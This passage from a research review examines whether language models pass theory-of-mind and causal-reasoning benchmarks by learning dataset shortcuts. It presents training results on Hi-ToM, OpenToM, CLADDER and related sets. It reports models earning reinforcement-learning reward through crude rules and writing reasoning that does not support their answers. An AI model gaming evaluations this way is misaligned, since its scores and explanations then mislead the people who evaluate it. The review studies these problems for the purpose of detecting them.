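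Lu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks may not require explicit, human-like reasoning about beliefs. A model could instead track beliefs implicitly in its activations and then answer directly, so the comparison does not show that the models used shortcuts. But it is suspicious that a model with half a billion parameters scored 88% on fourth-order questions when GPT-4o scored 46%. The audit by Zhong and colleagues also flagged Hi-ToM, ToMi and ExploreToM, the source of every test in the table.

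### Skills that stay with their dataset

Sarangi and Salam tested whether what a model learns from one dataset helps on others. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each. They kept two other tests out of training. One was OpenToM. The other used FANToM's conversations but asked for a list of everyone who knew something, instead of a yes or no. Scores are percentages, and the untrained model also wrote out its reasoning:

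| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model did much better on the datasets it had trained on and hardly better on anything else. Even training on all three left scores on OpenToM unchanged. FANToM's list questions are harder than yes/no questions, but a model that had learned to work out who knows what should have improved on them at least a little.

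Sarangi and Salam also trained a model only on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions. Its scores closely follow the estimates given earlier for a crude rule, which names the place where the object was when the first character left:

| Nested beliefs | Trained on fourth-order questions | First-exit rule (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 39% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 61% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 78% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 90% |

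The model scored four to nine points below the estimate at every level, which is consistent with following the rule and making occasional errors. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the rising scores of the model trained on one to three nested beliefs, which still got 73% of first-order questions right. Confirming the shortcut would require comparing the model's answers with the rule's on each question.

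### Datasets with and without known shortcuts

Lu and colleagues found that training also improved scores on ToMi, which was not in their training data, while Sarangi and Salam found almost no improvement on new datasets. Experiments by Zhong and colleagues suggest an explanation. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, which has known shortcuts, and on OpenToM and ToMATO, where their audit found none. The table shows percentage accuracy on each dataset after training on it, and on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM:

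| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| Answers only | 95.8 | 34.2 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 96.1 | 34.0 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, written reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 | 89.1 | 90.0 |

On ExploreToM, the model that wrote out its reasoning did slightly worse than the others. On OpenToM it did best, scoring six points higher than the model trained on answers alone. Both models averaged 95% on first-order questions, so the lead came from the harder ones. The model that wrote out its reasoning scored 88% on second-order questions, compared with 77% for the answer-only model, and it scored 11 points higher on questions about a character's attitude.

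If a simple rule answers nearly every question, a model can learn that rule from the answers, and written reasoning adds little. This would explain why Lu and colleagues found that written reasoning gave no advantage. It would also explain the results of Sarangi and Salam, whose three training sets all had known shortcuts. Their models could earn the reward by learning rules that were useless on OpenToM.

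The fall on Hi-ToM, from 43.6% to about 35%, is probably real, since Sarangi and Salam found a similar drop after training on ExploreToM. But it may not mean that the model reasons less well about beliefs, because Hi-ToM was itself flagged for a rule based on when characters leave. The model may instead have learned a habit from ExploreToM, such as naming the last container, that conflicts with Hi-ToM's pattern.

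Better evidence comes from a model trained on OpenToM and tested on ToMATO. Training with written reasoning raised the score from 67.5% to 70.4%, while training on answers alone lowered it to 56.8%. The gain is small, but neither dataset has a known shortcut. When GPT-5 rewrote OpenToM stories to change the answer, accuracy fell by 8 points for the model trained with written reasoning and by 17 points for the model trained on answers alone.

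The datasets differ in more than their shortcuts. Written reasoning may do better on OpenToM simply because some of its questions are harder, and scores on ExploreToM may be too high to separate the methods. The studies' training settings also differ. For answer-only training, Zhong and colleagues used a learning rate (how much each step changes the model) 20 times lower than for reinforcement learning, while Lu and colleagues used one 20 times higher. A cleaner experiment would use two versions of the same stories, one with the shortcut and one without, and tune each method separately.

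### Causal questions from a public generator

Similar doubts apply to generated questions about cause and effect. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLADDER, a program that generates yes/no questions of this kind, in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. Suppose a question says that 30% of patients recover without a drug and 60% with it, and asks whether the drug increases the chance of recovery. The intended reasoning includes checking whether something else, such as the patients' age, explains the difference. But a model can answer many CLADDER questions of this type correctly just by comparing the first two percentages and noting whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

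Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as these numbers and the presence of certain words. It answered 87% of new CLADDER questions correctly. They also fine-tuned four open language models on public CLADDER data. All four scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, above 80% after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000.

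The researchers tested whether these gains would hold on questions from a different generator by using CounterBench, an independent set of causal questions with similar wording. After training on 4,000 CLADDER examples, the four models scored 59% to 72% on CounterBench, compared with about 50% before training, so the gains carried over only in part. This improvement does not necessarily reflect causal reasoning, because the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench.

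Commercial models did well on CLADDER without this training. GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on CLADDER with reasoning switched on, but only 50.3% on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues think such models were probably trained on public CLADDER data and learned its patterns. When the researchers removed the description of what causes what, along with other background, five frontier models' scores fell by at most 4.2 points. The models still scored well above chance when the researchers removed all the probabilities needed to calculate an answer.

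These tests show that a model can often answer without the missing information but, like partial-input baselines, they do not show that the model ignores that information when it is present.

The detailed scores are also evidence against the idea that the models had absorbed CLADDER's patterns. The easiest pattern is in its questions about collider bias, a false association that appears between two unrelated causes of the same effect when only cases where the effect occurred are considered. The generator sets the answer to these questions according to whether they ask if one thing affects another or if it does *not*. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should do well on them. The random forest scored 100%, but GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol 70%, both with reasoning switched on.

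Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4% to 94.7%, which exposure to CLADDER alone can't explain. The CounterBench results are odd too, since every commercial model, old or new, scored between 48% and 53%. The prompt asked for one-word answers, and a problem with the format or the labels might produce such uniform scores. Checking a sample of the models' wrong answers by hand would help rule this out.

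### Written reasoning as evidence

A model can give a correct answer with a poor explanation. Zhong and colleagues describe a model trained on shortcut-prone data that was asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are. It wrote that Jack had stayed in the room after someone moved the beans to a red envelope. It then concluded that Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks they are there, without mentioning what Nathan or Emma had seen.

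Zhong and colleagues also had language models rate written reasoning. The average rating for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 out of 10 after training on OpenToM, but fell from 4.5 to 1.0 after training on ExploreToM, even though accuracy on ExploreToM rose to about 94%. Lu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their smaller models. During reinforcement learning, the responses of one with 1.5 billion parameters became 88% shorter, while its accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 41% to 79%.

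Models can also reason well and still answer incorrectly. On fourth-order questions, DeepSeek-V3 got the highest rating for its reasoning, 0.83 out of 1, but answered only 59% correctly. The best model that Lu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning was rated 0.72 and answered 94.5% correctly. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, about 15% of the trained model's errors came from choosing the wrong option after reasoning correctly.

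Both groups tested whether the written reasoning contained useful information by giving it to another model. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8% when Lu and colleagues gave it reasoning from their best model, and was still 77.3% when they removed the concluding sentence, which often contained the answer. Zhong and colleagues removed the final answers from their model's reasoning on OpenToM and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%.

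The text must therefore have contained information that helped with the answer. But a note about where the object was when the first character left would help even if the model that wrote it was following a shortcut. The tests also do not show whether that model used its own text to reach its answer.

A model may keep track of beliefs without writing anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on two 7-billion-parameter models. Simple probes could separately read a character's belief and the true state of the world from the models' activations, although this does not show that the models used both to answer.

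Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects the answer by changing a step and letting the model continue, as Chen and Ma did with family stories. In a false-belief story, one could replace "Isla left before the move" with "Isla saw the move" in the model's reasoning and leave the story unchanged. If the answer changes, the model is using that step. Researchers would still need to edit the story to find out whether the model normally gets the step from what Isla saw or from a rule about exits.
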